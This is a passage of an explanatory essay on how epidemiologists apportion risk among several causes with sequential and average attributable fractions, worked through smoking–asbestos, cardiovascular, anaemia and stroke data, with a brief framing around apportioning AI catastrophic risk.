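# Sequential attributable fractions: why risk shares depend on the order in which causes are removed

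## What an attributable fraction measures, and why separate fractions do not add up

When a harm has several causes, people who want to prevent it or have to pay for it ask how much of the risk is due to each cause. Epidemiologists usually answer with an attributable fraction, the proportion by which the total risk would fall if one cause were absent. Fractions calculated separately for each cause generally do not add up to the effect of removing all the causes together. A common way to get shares that do add up is to imagine removing the causes one at a time and to credit each with the further fall in risk that its removal brings. This share is called the cause's sequential attributable fraction, and its size depends on when in the sequence the cause is removed.

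The same question arises about how much of the catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is attributable to misalignment, misuse and racing. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing ends that their developers and users did not intend. Misuse means people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm. Racing means developers or states cutting safety effort to keep ahead of rivals. Epidemiology is a sensible place to start because epidemiologists have argued about the arithmetic since the 1950s and have actual cases to count.

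### A single factor

Here, a factor is any cause whose removal is being considered, and its reference level is the state it takes when "removed", e.g. never having smoked. The attributable fraction compares the actual world with one in which everybody had always been at the reference level. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, write it as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the exposure. In their first example, Richard Doll used his case-control study of lung cancer with Hill to compare 11,189 observed deaths in England and Wales with the 1,875 he would have expected had nobody smoked. The difference is 9,314 deaths, or 83% of the total.

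A smaller example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that 3,000 people in a population of 7,000 have some exposure which doubles their risk of a disease from 1% to 2%. Sixty of them fall ill, along with 40 of the 4,000 unexposed, which makes 100 cases. At the reference level all 7,000 people would run a 1% risk and there would be 70 cases, so the attributable fraction is 30%. The same answer follows from a formula that needs only the proportion of cases with the exposure (here 0.6) and the relative risk, RR (here 2):

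0.6 × (1 − 1/RR) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

If only 300 people had the exposure, there would be 73 cases and the fraction would be about 4%, even though the exposure would be just as dangerous to each person who had it. An attributable fraction therefore describes a particular population at a particular time, and it cannot be assumed to apply to another.

It is also a causal claim. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that a definition which merely compares exposed people with unexposed people would let one calculate the heart disease "attributable" to visiting the doctor. They define the fraction through potential outcomes instead. Let Y = 1 mean that a randomly chosen person gets the disease, and let Y(0ⱼ) be what would have happened to that person with factor j at its reference level. Then

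attributable fraction of j = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0ⱼ) = 1)] / P(Y = 1)

Researchers have to estimate the second probability because it describes a situation nobody has observed. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well they adjust for other differences between exposed and unexposed people.

Even a perfect estimate would not give the proportion of cases in which the factor played a part. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers who were present at a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 cases would have been expected without the radiation. The excess is 6 out of 24, or 25%. If the radiation brought every leukaemia forward by five years, it contributed to all 24 cases, even though 18 of the men would have fallen ill within the 20 years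 anyway. If it instead caused six leukaemias outright and had no effect on the other men, it contributed to a quarter of the cases. The counts are the same either way, and more data of the same kind would not show which had happened. Epidemiologists normally estimate the excess fraction, which is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred by a stated date without the factor, and "attributable fraction" has that meaning from here on.

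### Joint fractions and double counting

The joint attributable fraction extends the definition to several factors. It is the proportion by which risk would fall if every factor in a set were at its reference level, so Y(0ⱼ) in the formula is replaced by the outcome under that condition. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, cites an Italian study in which an estimated 15.0% of breast cancer cases might have been avoidable if every woman had taken in at least 3,366 micrograms of beta-carotene a day. The estimate rose to 21.5% if every woman had also taken in at least 8.5 milligrams of vitamin E a day. The extra 6.5 percentage points are what vitamin E adds after beta-carotene intake has been raised, and they need not equal the attributable fraction of vitamin E on its own.

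To see why, suppose 100 people have a disease and there are two factors, A and B. Thirty fell ill because of A alone, 20 because of B alone, and 40 only because they had both. The other 10 would have fallen ill without either factor. Removing A alone prevents 70 cases and removing B alone prevents 60, so the separate fractions, 70% and 60%, add up to 130%, even though removing both factors prevents only 90 cases.

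This calculation is correct. The forty people who needed both causes count in both A's fraction and B's, since removing either cause would have saved them. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) credits this explanation to *Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (Rowe, Powell and Flanders, 2004). Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* lists it as a matter of debate whether fractions may add up to more than 100%. For fractions defined as above, there is little to debate. Each correctly measures the effect of removing one cause, and the error lies in adding them.

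The disability caused by phenylketonuria requires both a defective metabolic gene and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine, so the attributable fraction is 100% for the gene and 100% for the diet. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, uses this example to argue against a long tradition of dividing disease between nature and nurture. She also discusses a table that Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981, which estimated the proportion of American cancer deaths due to tobacco (30%), diet (35%) and other factors. Their best estimates happened to add up to 97%, and although they had warned that the proportions were not mutually exclusive, readers still treated the table as a complete division of the causes of cancer. When Peto reissued it in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

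Krieger overstates the point, though, when she writes that the fractions for different causes must add up to more than 100%. Two factors with fractions of 10% each add up to 20%, no matter how many cases need both. Her claim holds if the list of causes is so complete that every case is counted under at least two of them, but few published lists are that complete.

The sum can also fall short of the joint fraction. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme whom a machine-gun bullet kills ten seconds before a shell bursts in his trench. They use him to separate causes from excess deaths, but he serves here too. If the shell would certainly have killed him, taking away the machine gun would not have saved him (or not for long), and taking away the shell would not have saved him either. Taking away both would. He therefore adds nothing to either separate fraction and counts in full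 towards the joint one. For two factors that only ever do harm, the general relation is:

sum of the separate fractions − joint fraction = share of cases that needed both factors − share of cases for which either factor was enough

Separate fractions add up exactly when those two shares are equal, most simply when both are zero.

Researchers can seldom tell from real data which cases are of which kind. *Regression methods for estimating attributable risk in population-based case-control studies* (Coughlin, Nass and colleagues, 1991) compared two statistical models in a study of childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour. Mason and Tu give the figures from the conventional logistic model: 0.558 for birthweight, 0.521 for the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat, and 0.791 for the two jointly. The separate fractions add up to 1.079, which is more than all the cases, even though the researchers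 had adjusted each factor for the other. Adjustment deals with confounding, such as the possibility that mothers who eat more processed meat also have babies of a different weight, but it does not prevent double counting.

Most of the overlap seems to come from the model. In a logistic model without special terms for combinations, each factor multiplies the odds of disease by the same amount whether or not the other is present. For a rare disease and two unrelated factors, removing the first would leave 0.442 of the risk, and removing the second would leave 0.479 of that, or 0.212 of the original. The joint fraction would be 0.788, close to the published 0.791. Coughlin and colleagues also fitted an additive model, in which each factor adds a fixed amount of risk, and the separate fractions from that model did sum to the joint one. Both models fitted the data well, so the study cannot show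 whether any children would have escaped the tumour by avoiding either exposure alone, or how many. The figures show how large double counting can be under a standard method, but they are weak evidence about astrocytoma.

Courts awarding compensation must still decide who pays for the cases that needed both causes. Greenland and Robins consider people with lung cancer who both smoked and worked with asbestos. If the party responsible for each exposure paid in proportion to its own attributable fraction, the awards could come to more than the loss. They propose that each party pay for the cases that its exposure alone explains, and that the parties split the cases that needed both in some agreed proportion. In the example of the hundred patients, an even split would assign 50 cases to A and 40 to B, while assigning all the shared cases to A would give 70 and 20. The total is 90 either way.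 Both causes were necessary in the shared cases, so there is no medical reason to prefer one split over the other, and Greenland and Robins call the choice "a legal rather than a scientific problem". They add that courts at the time usually made the asbestos party pay in full.

Epidemiologists were slow to take up the division itself. Levin usually gets credit for the attributable fraction because of a 1953 paper on lung cancer, although Krieger notes that Doll and Cornfield had each proposed the idea in 1951. Levin's formula uses the proportion of the population that is exposed. Miettinen's 1974 formula, used in the small example above, instead uses the proportion of cases that are exposed, and it remains valid with a relative risk adjusted for confounding. Even so, Hanley (2001), in *A heuristic approach to the formulas for population attributable fraction*, found that most textbooks covered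 only Levin's. In 1995 Eide and Gefeller considered several factors at once and introduced the sequential fraction and its average over all possible orders.

### What "removal" means

All of these quantities depend on a hypothetical world in which some factor is at its reference level, but the notation alone does not specify what that world is like. Ferguson and colleagues take "removed" to mean always absent, so for tobacco the comparison is with a population in which it never existed. A ban that took effect tomorrow would achieve less, because some people have already smoked for thirty years. Mansournia and Altman add that complete removal is often unrealistic, and they point to the generalised impact fraction, which measures the effect of lowering an exposure to some stated level above zero.

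A deeper difficulty arises when a factor summarizes many things. In a study of stroke, Ferguson and colleagues set the reference level for diet at a score in the healthiest third of participants. Different diets can produce such a score, and they may differ in their effects on stroke risk, so "the risk if everyone had a good diet score" is not a single number. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, raises the same objection about deaths from obesity. A population's death rate would differ depending on whether it became thin through better food and more exercise, through liposuction, or in a catastrophe, and an estimate of deaths "attributable to obesity" need not match the outcome in any of these cases.

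Researchers can also inflate a fraction at will through their choice of reference level. Levine observes that naming "age over 15" as the risk factor for breast cancer could give an attributable fraction of 100%. That figure is obviously useless, but milder versions of the problem are harder to spot. A broader definition of exposure raises the fraction whenever the newly included people have a higher risk than those who remain unexposed.

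The same data can also give different fractions for the same factor, depending on whether other risk factors are allowed to change with it. Levine reads the fraction as assuming that every other risk factor stays the same, and doubts that any available intervention would achieve this. Ferguson and colleagues allow a change in one factor to affect others, so if a better diet also lowers blood pressure, that benefit counts towards diet.

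Levine, following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, concludes that partitioning causation among forces that act together is meaningless. As the phenylketonuria example suggests, this seems right if the shares are supposed to measure how much of the outcome each factor caused. The objection does not apply to a comparison between two scenarios described in enough detail, and Levine accepts that a fraction tied to a specific intervention can be informative.

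That detail matters more for the AI hazards than for smoking. There is no racing in a world with a single developer, or in a world where many developers all keep to a safety agreement. We have no reason to expect the same amount of misuse or misalignment in both, so a figure for the risk due to racing means little unless its author says which of these worlds it refers to.

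## How removal order changes each factor's share

Even when a researcher has defined each removal exactly, a factor's share of the risk can depend on the order of removal. In the earlier example of a hundred patients, removing A first prevents 70 cases, including the 40 that needed both factors, and removing B afterwards prevents 20 more. Removing B first prevents 60 cases, including the same 40, and removing A afterwards prevents 30 more. The same 10 patients remain in either order, but A's share is 70% if it is removed first and 30% if it is removed second.

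### The definition and the constant total

Let R(S) stand for the risk when every factor in a set S is at its reference level, and R(none) for the risk as things are. The sequential attributable fraction of a factor j, after the factors in S have gone, is

[R(S) − R(S and j)] / R(none)

Ferguson and colleagues state this in terms of potential outcomes, where R(S) is the probability P(Y(0ₛ) = 1). If S is empty, the formula gives the ordinary attributable fraction of j. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, write the same quantity as the joint attributable fraction of S and j minus that of S. They suggest that this quantity could help in choosing the next target for a health campaign after an earlier campaign, such as one against smoking, has succeeded.

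The shares in any one order add up to the joint fraction. For three factors in the order A, B, C, the falls in risk are

[R(none) − R(A)] + [R(A) − R(A and B)] + [R(A and B) − R(A, B and C)]

R(A) and R(A and B) are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave R(none) − R(A, B and C). Dividing this difference by R(none) gives the joint attributable fraction. The order C, A, B has different intermediate risks, but they also cancel and leave the same difference. This holds for any number of factors, even if some removals don't lower the risk.

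The proof assumes that the final risk depends only on which factors have been removed, regardless of order. This holds when "removed" means always absent. But a government that tackled alcohol in one decade and tobacco in the next might end up with a different population from one that did the reverse, so the proof does not necessarily apply to real programmes carried out over time.

K factors can be removed in K! different orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), but a factor's share depends only on which of the other K − 1 factors have already been removed, not on their order. Each of those factors has either been removed or not, so a factor has at most 2^(K−1) possible shares. With three factors, there are six orders and up to four possible shares per factor. With ten, there are 3,628,800 orders and up to 512 possible shares per factor, and a researcher can calculate all the shares from 1,023 joint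 fractions, one for every non-empty set of factors.

With three or more factors, a factor's largest and smallest shares can occur when it is removed in the middle of the order rather than first or last. Suppose that 50 of 100 cases need both A and B, and that the other 50 occur if either A or C is present. A's share is 50% whether it is removed first or last. If only B is removed before it, A's share is zero, because the first 50 cases are already gone and C is enough to cause the rest. If only C is removed before it, A's share is 100%.

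### Two factors, with smoking and asbestos as the example

With two factors, A's share is its own attributable fraction if it goes first. If it goes second, its share is the joint fraction minus B's fraction. Subtracting one from the other gives

A's share if first − A's share if second = A's fraction + B's fraction − joint fraction

The right-hand side stays the same if A and B swap places, so B gains or loses as many percentage points by being removed first as A does. The right-hand side is also the amount by which the sum of the separate fractions exceeds the joint fraction, so the effect of order is as large as the interaction between the factors.

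For factors that only do harm, the earlier relation implies that this amount is positive when cases that needed both factors outnumber cases for which either was enough. Each factor then has a larger share when removed first, because the first removal prevents all the cases that needed both, and they count toward that factor's share. When cases for which either factor was enough are more common, each factor has a larger share when removed second, because those cases still occur after the first removal and are prevented by the second.

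Smoking and asbestos show how large the effect of removal order can be. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes its lung cancer rates from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues. The risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone, and 4.51% with both.

Consider workers with both exposures, and suppose that the differences between these rates are entirely causal. Without smoking, their risk would fall from 4.51% to 0.67%, a drop of 3.84 points, or 85.1% of the original risk. Removing asbestos as well would lower it to 0.12%, a further drop of 12.2% of the original risk. If asbestos is removed first, its share is 78.9% and smoking's is 18.4%.

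| Factor | Share if removed first | Share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 85.1% | 18.4% | 51.8% |
| Asbestos | 78.9% | 12.2% | 45.6% |

Both orders account for 97.3% of the risk, and the other 2.7% is what these workers would face with neither exposure. Each factor gains 66.7 percentage points by going first. Someone who wanted to blame the employer could truthfully say that asbestos accounts for 79% of the risk, and the employer's lawyer could truthfully say 12%. (Both figures apply only to workers with both exposures.)

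Smoking's sequential fraction is 18.4% when it is removed after asbestos, but it accounts for 0.83 of the 0.95 percentage points that remain at that stage, or 87.4% of the risk these workers still run. The sequential fraction is much lower because it divides the same 0.83 points by the original risk of 4.51%. A factor removed late in the order can therefore have a low sequential fraction and still account for most of the remaining risk.

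Changing one of the four rates is enough to reverse the pattern. Luo and colleagues also examine an invented data set in which the risk with asbestos alone is 4.00% instead of 0.67%. Smoking's share is then 11.3% if it is removed first and 18.4% if it is removed second, while asbestos's share is 78.9% if removed first and 86.0% if removed second. Asbestos does nearly all its damage without smoking in this data set, and either exposure alone must have been enough for some of the workers, so removing smoking first would not help them.

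### The average over all orders

The average attributable fraction is the mean of a factor's sequential fractions over all K! orders of the K factors. With two factors, it is the midpoint of the factor's two shares. With three, a factor goes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its first-place and last-place shares each have a weight of one third, and its two possible middle shares each have a weight of one sixth. The averages add up to the joint fraction because the shares do so in every order. With many factors, researchers usually sample the orders. Ferguson and colleagues used 10,000 random orders for the ten factors in their stroke study.

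For the doubly exposed workers, the average is 51.8% for smoking and 45.6% for asbestos. Luo and colleagues get the same figures without mentioning removal orders. To decide how much responsibility each exposure should bear, they divide workers who had both exposures and developed lung cancer into types, according to what would have happened under each combination of exposures. If only one exposure mattered, it bears all the responsibility. If the worker needed both exposures to fall ill, or if either would have been enough, the two share it equally. If the worker would have fallen ill anyway, neither bears any. Averaging over the types gives 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for the worker's background risk.

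The two methods have to agree. A case that needed both exposures is credited to whichever is removed first, and a case where either was enough is credited to whichever is removed second. Each exposure is therefore credited once across the two orders, so the credit is split evenly.

The data do not show how many workers belong to each type. According to Luo and colleagues, between 66.7% and 78.9% of the cases needed both exposures, and for up to 12.2% either one was enough. The difference between these two proportions is always 66.7%, which is also the difference between a factor's share when it is removed first and its share when it is removed second. The average of those two shares can therefore be exact even though the mix of cases is unknown.

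Both methods assume an even split, so their agreement is not independent evidence that 51.8% is the correct share for smoking. Luo and colleagues show how much the shares depend on that assumption. A rule that treats negligent workplace exposure to asbestos as more blameworthy than smoking gives asbestos between 56.2% and 57.4%. Another rule assigns part of the responsibility to the worker's own susceptibility and gives smoking 32.6%, asbestos 30.1% and the background 37.4%. Luo and colleagues do not try to settle which rule is right.

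Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, call the average the most plausible of the methods they compared and mention as an advantage that the averages do not add up to more than 100%. The shares in any single order don't either, so this is no reason to prefer the average to a single order. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* makes the related claim that averaging resolves the apparent arbitrariness of the sequence. Averaging does spare the researcher from choosing an order, but removing smoking from these workers would prevent 85.1% of the original risk if asbestos was still there and 18.4% if it was not, and in neither case the average of 51.8%.

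Eide and Gefeller's sequential method includes the interaction between smoking and asbestos in the factors' shares, where it accounts for most of smoking's 85.1%, but does not report it separately. Mason and Tu are therefore not quite right to object that the method leaves no room for interaction because it assigns whatever remains of the joint fraction to the later factors. The interaction could be reported separately: 18.4% of the risk is due to smoking without asbestos, 12.2% to asbestos without smoking, 66.7% to the combination and 2.7% to neither. This breakdown does not depend on the order of removal, but it leaves two-thirds of the risk unassigned to either factor, so it does not help a court that has to divide damages.

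### Necessary causes and independent risks

Order matters most when every case needs every factor. Removing any one factor then brings the risk to zero, so the first one removed gets a 100% share and the others get nothing. Removing phenylalanine from the diet first attributes all the disability from phenylketonuria to diet and none to the gene, while removing the gene first reverses the shares. With ten necessary causes, the first one removed would get 100% and the other nine zero, so each cause's share would average 10% over all possible orders.

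Independent risks behave in the opposite way. Suppose two possible catastrophes each have a 90% chance of happening and neither affects the other. The chance that at least one happens is 99%. Removing one lowers this to 90%, so the first one removed accounts for 9/99, or about 9%, of the total risk. Removing the other lowers the risk from 90% to zero, so it accounts for about 91%, solely because it was removed second.

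Order matters because escaping one catastrophe does little for someone who will probably die in the other. Removing a hazard lowers total risk by that hazard's own probability multiplied by the probability of surviving all the remaining hazards. That survival probability rises as more hazards are removed. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with partial reductions. If the chance of surviving one catastrophe is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% by forty points, to 80%, would double this to 3.2%, but raising the 4% by only five points, to 9%, would bring it to 3.6%.

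Few people see this intuitively. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. They spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little weight to humanity's initial chance of surviving each disaster.

Removal order matters much less when the risks are small. Two independent risks of 10% combine to 19%, and the first one removed accounts for 47% of that total and the second for 53%. With two risks of 1%, the split is 49.7% to 50.3%. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020) that order makes little difference when all the risks are close to zero. When the risks are unequal, order changes the smaller one's share proportionally more. If one risk is 90% and the other 10%, the larger accounts for 89% of the total if removed first and 99% if removed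 second, while the smaller accounts for 1% if removed first and 11% if removed second.

### When removing one factor changes another

Ferguson and colleagues describe two ways that removing one factor can change the share of a factor removed later. The earlier removal may already have prevented cases that the later one would have prevented, or it may have changed how common the remaining factors are. A better diet, for example, prevents some strokes that treating high blood pressure would also have prevented, and it leaves fewer people with high blood pressure.

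The smoking and asbestos shares involve only the first channel, because Luo and colleagues assume that neither exposure affects the other. The first channel also needs a small extension to cover the independent catastrophes, where removing the first cause leaves cases that removing the second then prevents.

Most published calculations include the first channel and leave out the second, as Ferguson and colleagues say their own earlier software did. This understates the effect of removing an upstream factor first, that is, a factor that changes how common or severe another one is. (A later section gives an example of such a causal chain.) Mason and Tu quote a similar complaint by Rowe and colleagues about average fractions, that it is unrealistic to eliminate one risk factor completely while the prevalence of another stays the same. The complaint applies to the usual estimates but not to the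 definition. Ferguson and colleagues let each removal change the other factors in a simulated population, then calculate the sequential fractions from the result.

The second channel can also reduce a factor's share. In Ferguson and colleagues' stroke model, binge drinking directly raises the risk of stroke by 82.8% and the odds of high blood pressure by 65%, but it lowers the odds of having one of the worst blood lipid ratios by 44%. Removing alcohol therefore makes people's lipids worse, which cancels part of the benefit. Alcohol's average share is 1.7% with only direct effects and 1.4% with indirect effects included. Ferguson and colleagues warn that these links may not all be causal, since people with heart trouble may have cut down on drinking after their diagnosis.

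If the offsetting effect is strong enough, the share becomes negative. Suppose that the current risk is 10%, and that A does some harm of its own but also reduces the harm B does. Without A the risk would be 12%, without B it would be 6%, and without either it would be 2%. If A is removed first, its share is −20% and B's is 100%. If B is removed first, each share is 40%. The shares add up to 80% in either order. The negative share is correct because removing A alone would raise the risk. It also offsets part of B's share, which is why B's share can be 100% even though a fifth of the original risk remains.

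Ferguson and O'Connell mention that an attributable fraction can also turn negative when researchers count cases over many years. A factor may cause a disease and also kill people by other means. Without the factor, more people would live long enough to develop the disease, so after enough years the total number of cases could be higher.

### When the order stops mattering

Order has no effect if each factor adds a fixed amount of risk regardless of which others are present. If the total risk is 10%, of which A adds three percentage points and B adds two, their shares are 30% and 20% in every order. Such factors do not interact, in the sense used here. Statistical independence is not enough to make order irrelevant, since the two 90% catastrophes are independent and order still changes their shares tenfold. Leaving interaction terms out of a logistic model does not make order irrelevant either.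 On the logistic figures for childhood astrocytoma, birthweight would get 55.8% of the risk if it were removed first and 27.0% if it were removed second.

Even when effects add up within each person, a factor's share can still depend on the order of removal if one factor makes another more common. Mason and Tu give the example of smoking in pregnancy, which may make low birthweight more common. Even if low birthweight does the same harm to every child, removing smoking first would then prevent some of the harm that would otherwise be attributed to low birthweight.

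Order also matters little when the reductions are small, even for factors that interact strongly. Suppose that, among workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos, a random one in twenty had never smoked, and a separately chosen random one in twenty had never been exposed to asbestos. The change in smoking prevents 4.3% of the original risk if it comes first and 4.1% if it comes second. These figures are close because the two groups hardly overlap. With complete removal, they were 85.1% and 18.4%.

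Most real policies make partial changes, so this helps anyone comparing two modest proposals. The results do not scale up, though. Multiplying each small first-place effect by twenty gives 85.1% for smoking and 78.9% for asbestos, which add up to 164% because some cases are again counted twice.

When factors multiply the risk, the order disappears on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the baseline risk is 1%, one factor multiplies it by 4 and another multiplies it by 2, so that people with both run a risk of 8%. If the fourfold factor goes first, the risk falls from 8% to 2% and then to 1%, which gives shares of 75% and 12.5%. If the twofold factor goes first, the risk falls from 8% to 4% and then to 1%, and the fourfold factor gets 37.5% against 50% for the other. The ranking has reversed. In logarithms, however,

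log 8 = log 4 + log 2

and since log 4 is twice log 2, the fourfold factor always gets two-thirds and the twofold factor one-third. At least one study of AI and cyber risk, which a later section discusses, uses a scale of this kind.

Real factors seldom multiply exactly, but smoking and asbestos come close. Smoking multiplies the lung cancer risk by 7.9 among people without asbestos exposure and by 6.7 among people with it. On the log scale, smoking's share is 52.6% if it is removed first and 57.1% if it is removed second. The log scale shrinks the gap between the two orders from 66.7 percentage points to 4.5, and smoking's share is now slightly larger when it is removed second.

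The scale must match how the factors combine. For independent catastrophes, the chances of survival multiply, so their logarithms add, and the shares should be calculated from the logarithm of survival. On this scale, the two 90% risks get half each in either order, and a 90% risk and a 10% risk get about 96% and 4%.

These shares no longer measure the proportion of cases that a removal would prevent. The fourfold factor's two-thirds is a share of the total reduction in log risk, and no removal in the example prevents two-thirds of either the total cases or the excess cases. Removing that factor prevents six points of risk if the other factor is still present and three if it is not. To estimate how many people a removal would save, a health department would still need to know whether the other factor was present.

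The log share also fails when a removal brings the risk to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Necessary causes therefore have no log shares. When a removal brings the risk close to zero, the shares are sensitive to small differences in the remaining risk. If removing one factor took the risk from 8% to 0.01%, a second factor that doubled the risk would have a log share of about 9%. If the risk fell to 0.0001% instead, the second factor's share would be about 6%, although the two remaining risks differ by less than one case per ten thousand people.

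## How much the order matters in health data

The smoking and asbestos shares came from four published rates, one for each combination of exposures. With ten exposures there are at least 1,024 combinations, and many apply to few people or none. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model to the data they have and use it to predict how many cases would remain as they remove each factor in turn.

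### Estimating the shares

Rückinger and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which uses logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of disease from their exposures and characteristics such as age.

1. Fit the model to the real data, with all the factors and any confounders included.
2. Set the first factor to its reference level for everybody and leave the rest of the data alone. On paper, every smoker becomes someone who never smoked.
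3. Use the model to calculate each person's probability of disease with the altered data. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of cases.
4. Subtract the expected cases from the observed cases and divide by the observed cases. The result is the first factor's share.
5. Keep the first factor at its reference level, change the second one as well, and predict again. The further fall in cases, divided by the original number, is the second factor's share. Continue until no factors are left.

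In the American survey that Rückinger and colleagues analysed, 279 people had cardiovascular disease. If everybody had been under 60, the model would have predicted about 128 cases, so 54.0% of the cases are attributed to age. If everybody had also been female, it would have predicted about 99, so a further 10.5% are attributed to being male.

Like most published calculations, this procedure leaves out the effect of one factor on another. In step 2, everyone's blood pressure stays the same when they "stop" smoking.

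### Chronic cough in Norway

Eide and Gefeller tested their method on a survey of Hordaland County in Norway. *Smoking habits and lifetime occupational exposure to gases or dusts* (1990) reports that 4,992 people aged 15 to 70 received a questionnaire and 90% returned it. Of those who replied, 39% smoked and 20% had quit. Exposure to gas or dust at work was more common among men (46%) than women (12%).

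The cough analysis covered smoking, exposure to gas or dust at work, and urban or rural residence in 4,270 people. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case control*, estimated the joint attributable fraction at 60.2%. Averaged over the six possible orders, the shares were 35.0% for smoking, 12.7% for residence and 12.5% for occupational exposure. They concluded that smoking should be a priority in efforts to reduce chronic cough.

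The 95% confidence interval for smoking's average share ran from 25.3% to 44.6%. So even with more than 4,000 people, the average could be wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction. The interval covers only the error from surveying a sample instead of the whole county, not how much smoking's share changes with the order in which causes are removed.

In the same paper, Ferguson and colleagues used the Hordaland data to test a problem that affects case-control studies. These studies compare people recruited because they have a disease with people who do not have it, so half the sample may be ill when only 9% of the population is. The researchers simulated 1,000 case-control studies of chronic cough. When they ignored the excess of ill people, smoking's average share came out at 27.4% instead of 35.0%, and the other two shares were more than a quarter too low. Weighting the participants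 to restore the true 9% removed the error.

### Cardiovascular disease in the United States

Rückinger and colleagues used data on 2,217 adults aged 40 or over from the 2005–2006 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They counted people as having cardiovascular disease if a health professional had told them that they had coronary heart disease, angina or a heart attack. Seven factors can be removed in 5,040 orders, and the paper gives the shares for two of these orders, one the reverse of the other.

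| Factor | Removed from the top of the table down | Removed from the bottom up | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 54.0% | 13.3% | 30.9% |
| Male sex | 10.5% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Hypertension | 11.9% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| High total cholesterol | 5.5% | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 3.2% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 3.9% | 20.8% | 11.4% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
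| Total | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

Smoking accounts for 20.8% of the risk if only diabetes is removed before it, but 3.9% if every other cause except diabetes is removed first. The share attributed to diabetes also varies with the order, from 11.0% to 1.3%.

No health programme could remove age or male sex, but their place in the order greatly changes the share of risk attributed to the other five factors. Those five together account for 25.8% of the risk if age and sex are removed first, and 70.4% if age and sex are removed last. The larger figure is the right measure of how much of the disease is preventable, because the real population will still include men and people over 60.

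Hypertension's average share of 15.7% is higher than its share in either published order, so some other orders must give it a larger share. Its share is larger when it is removed fifth, in the reverse order, than when it is removed third, because more of the risk remains at that point. The four factors removed before it in the reverse order eliminate 55.1% of the risk, whereas age and male sex eliminate 64.5% before it is removed third.

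The shares in the table change with the order almost entirely because the amount of risk left when each factor is removed changes. Removing hypertension eliminates 34% of the remaining risk in both orders. For smoking the figures are 26% and 23%, for age they are 54% and 58%, and for each of the other four factors they differ by about two points or less. As with childhood astrocytoma, much of this pattern may come from the logistic model. Rückinger and colleagues report no interaction terms and do not try an additive model, so the survey is weak evidence that these factors multiply each other's effects.

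The averages also depend on which factors are included. When Rückinger and colleagues refitted the model without hypertension, the joint fraction fell by only 3.7 percentage points, to 86.6%, although hypertension's average share had been 15.7%. Most of the difference went to age, whose average share rose from 30.9% to 37.4%.

### Anaemia in women and young children

Order seems to matter less for anaemia. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors in children* (Ko, Williams and colleagues, 2022) uses national surveys of 7,973 preschool children in ten countries and 15,141 women of reproductive age in eleven. The risk factors were deficiencies of iron, vitamin A, vitamin B12 and folate, inflammation, malaria and, for children in three countries, inherited blood disorders, though not every survey measured all of them.

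Ko and colleagues published averages over all removal orders, but not the shares for particular orders. They also calculated each factor's fraction separately with Levin's formula, which in effect treats each factor as the first one removed. In most countries the two results were close. Among women in Malawi, malaria's average share was 11%, compared with 13% to 16% from the separate calculations. Among children in Bangladesh, the average share for iron deficiency was about five percentage points higher than the separate figure. Ko and colleagues thought such differences were too small to affect decisions about health programmes.

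One likely reason is that many of the shares were small. If two unrelated factors each account for 10% of cases and their effects multiply, removing one lowers the other's share only from 10% to 9%. The comparison is indirect, though. An average can match the first-place share even if some orders give much larger shares and others much smaller ones, and the two calculations also adjust for confounding differently.

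The estimates varied far more between countries than between these methods. Iron deficiency accounted for 2% to 36% of anaemia in children, depending on the country.

### Stroke: ten factors and 10,000 orders

The most detailed results come from INTERSTROKE, a case-control study in 32 countries that matched stroke patients with people of the same age group, sex and region who had not had a stroke. Ferguson and colleagues (2020) analysed its data on ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off part of the brain's blood supply. Unlike the studies above, their analysis allows for the possibility that removing one risk factor changes the others.

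To do this, they had to assume which factors affect which. They arranged the variables in stages:

- **Background:** age, sex, region and education, which they adjusted for but did not remove.
- **Behaviour:** smoking, alcohol, physical inactivity, diet and stress.
- **Physiology:** high blood pressure, blood lipids and waist-to-hip ratio.
- **Early disease:** diabetes, and heart conditions such as atrial fibrillation.

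Each variable can affect stroke and the variables in later stages, but no effects run in the opposite direction. Ferguson and colleagues then fitted a separate model for each variable that has causes in this scheme. They weighted the participants to match a yearly rate of 3.5 first ischaemic strokes per 1,000 people.

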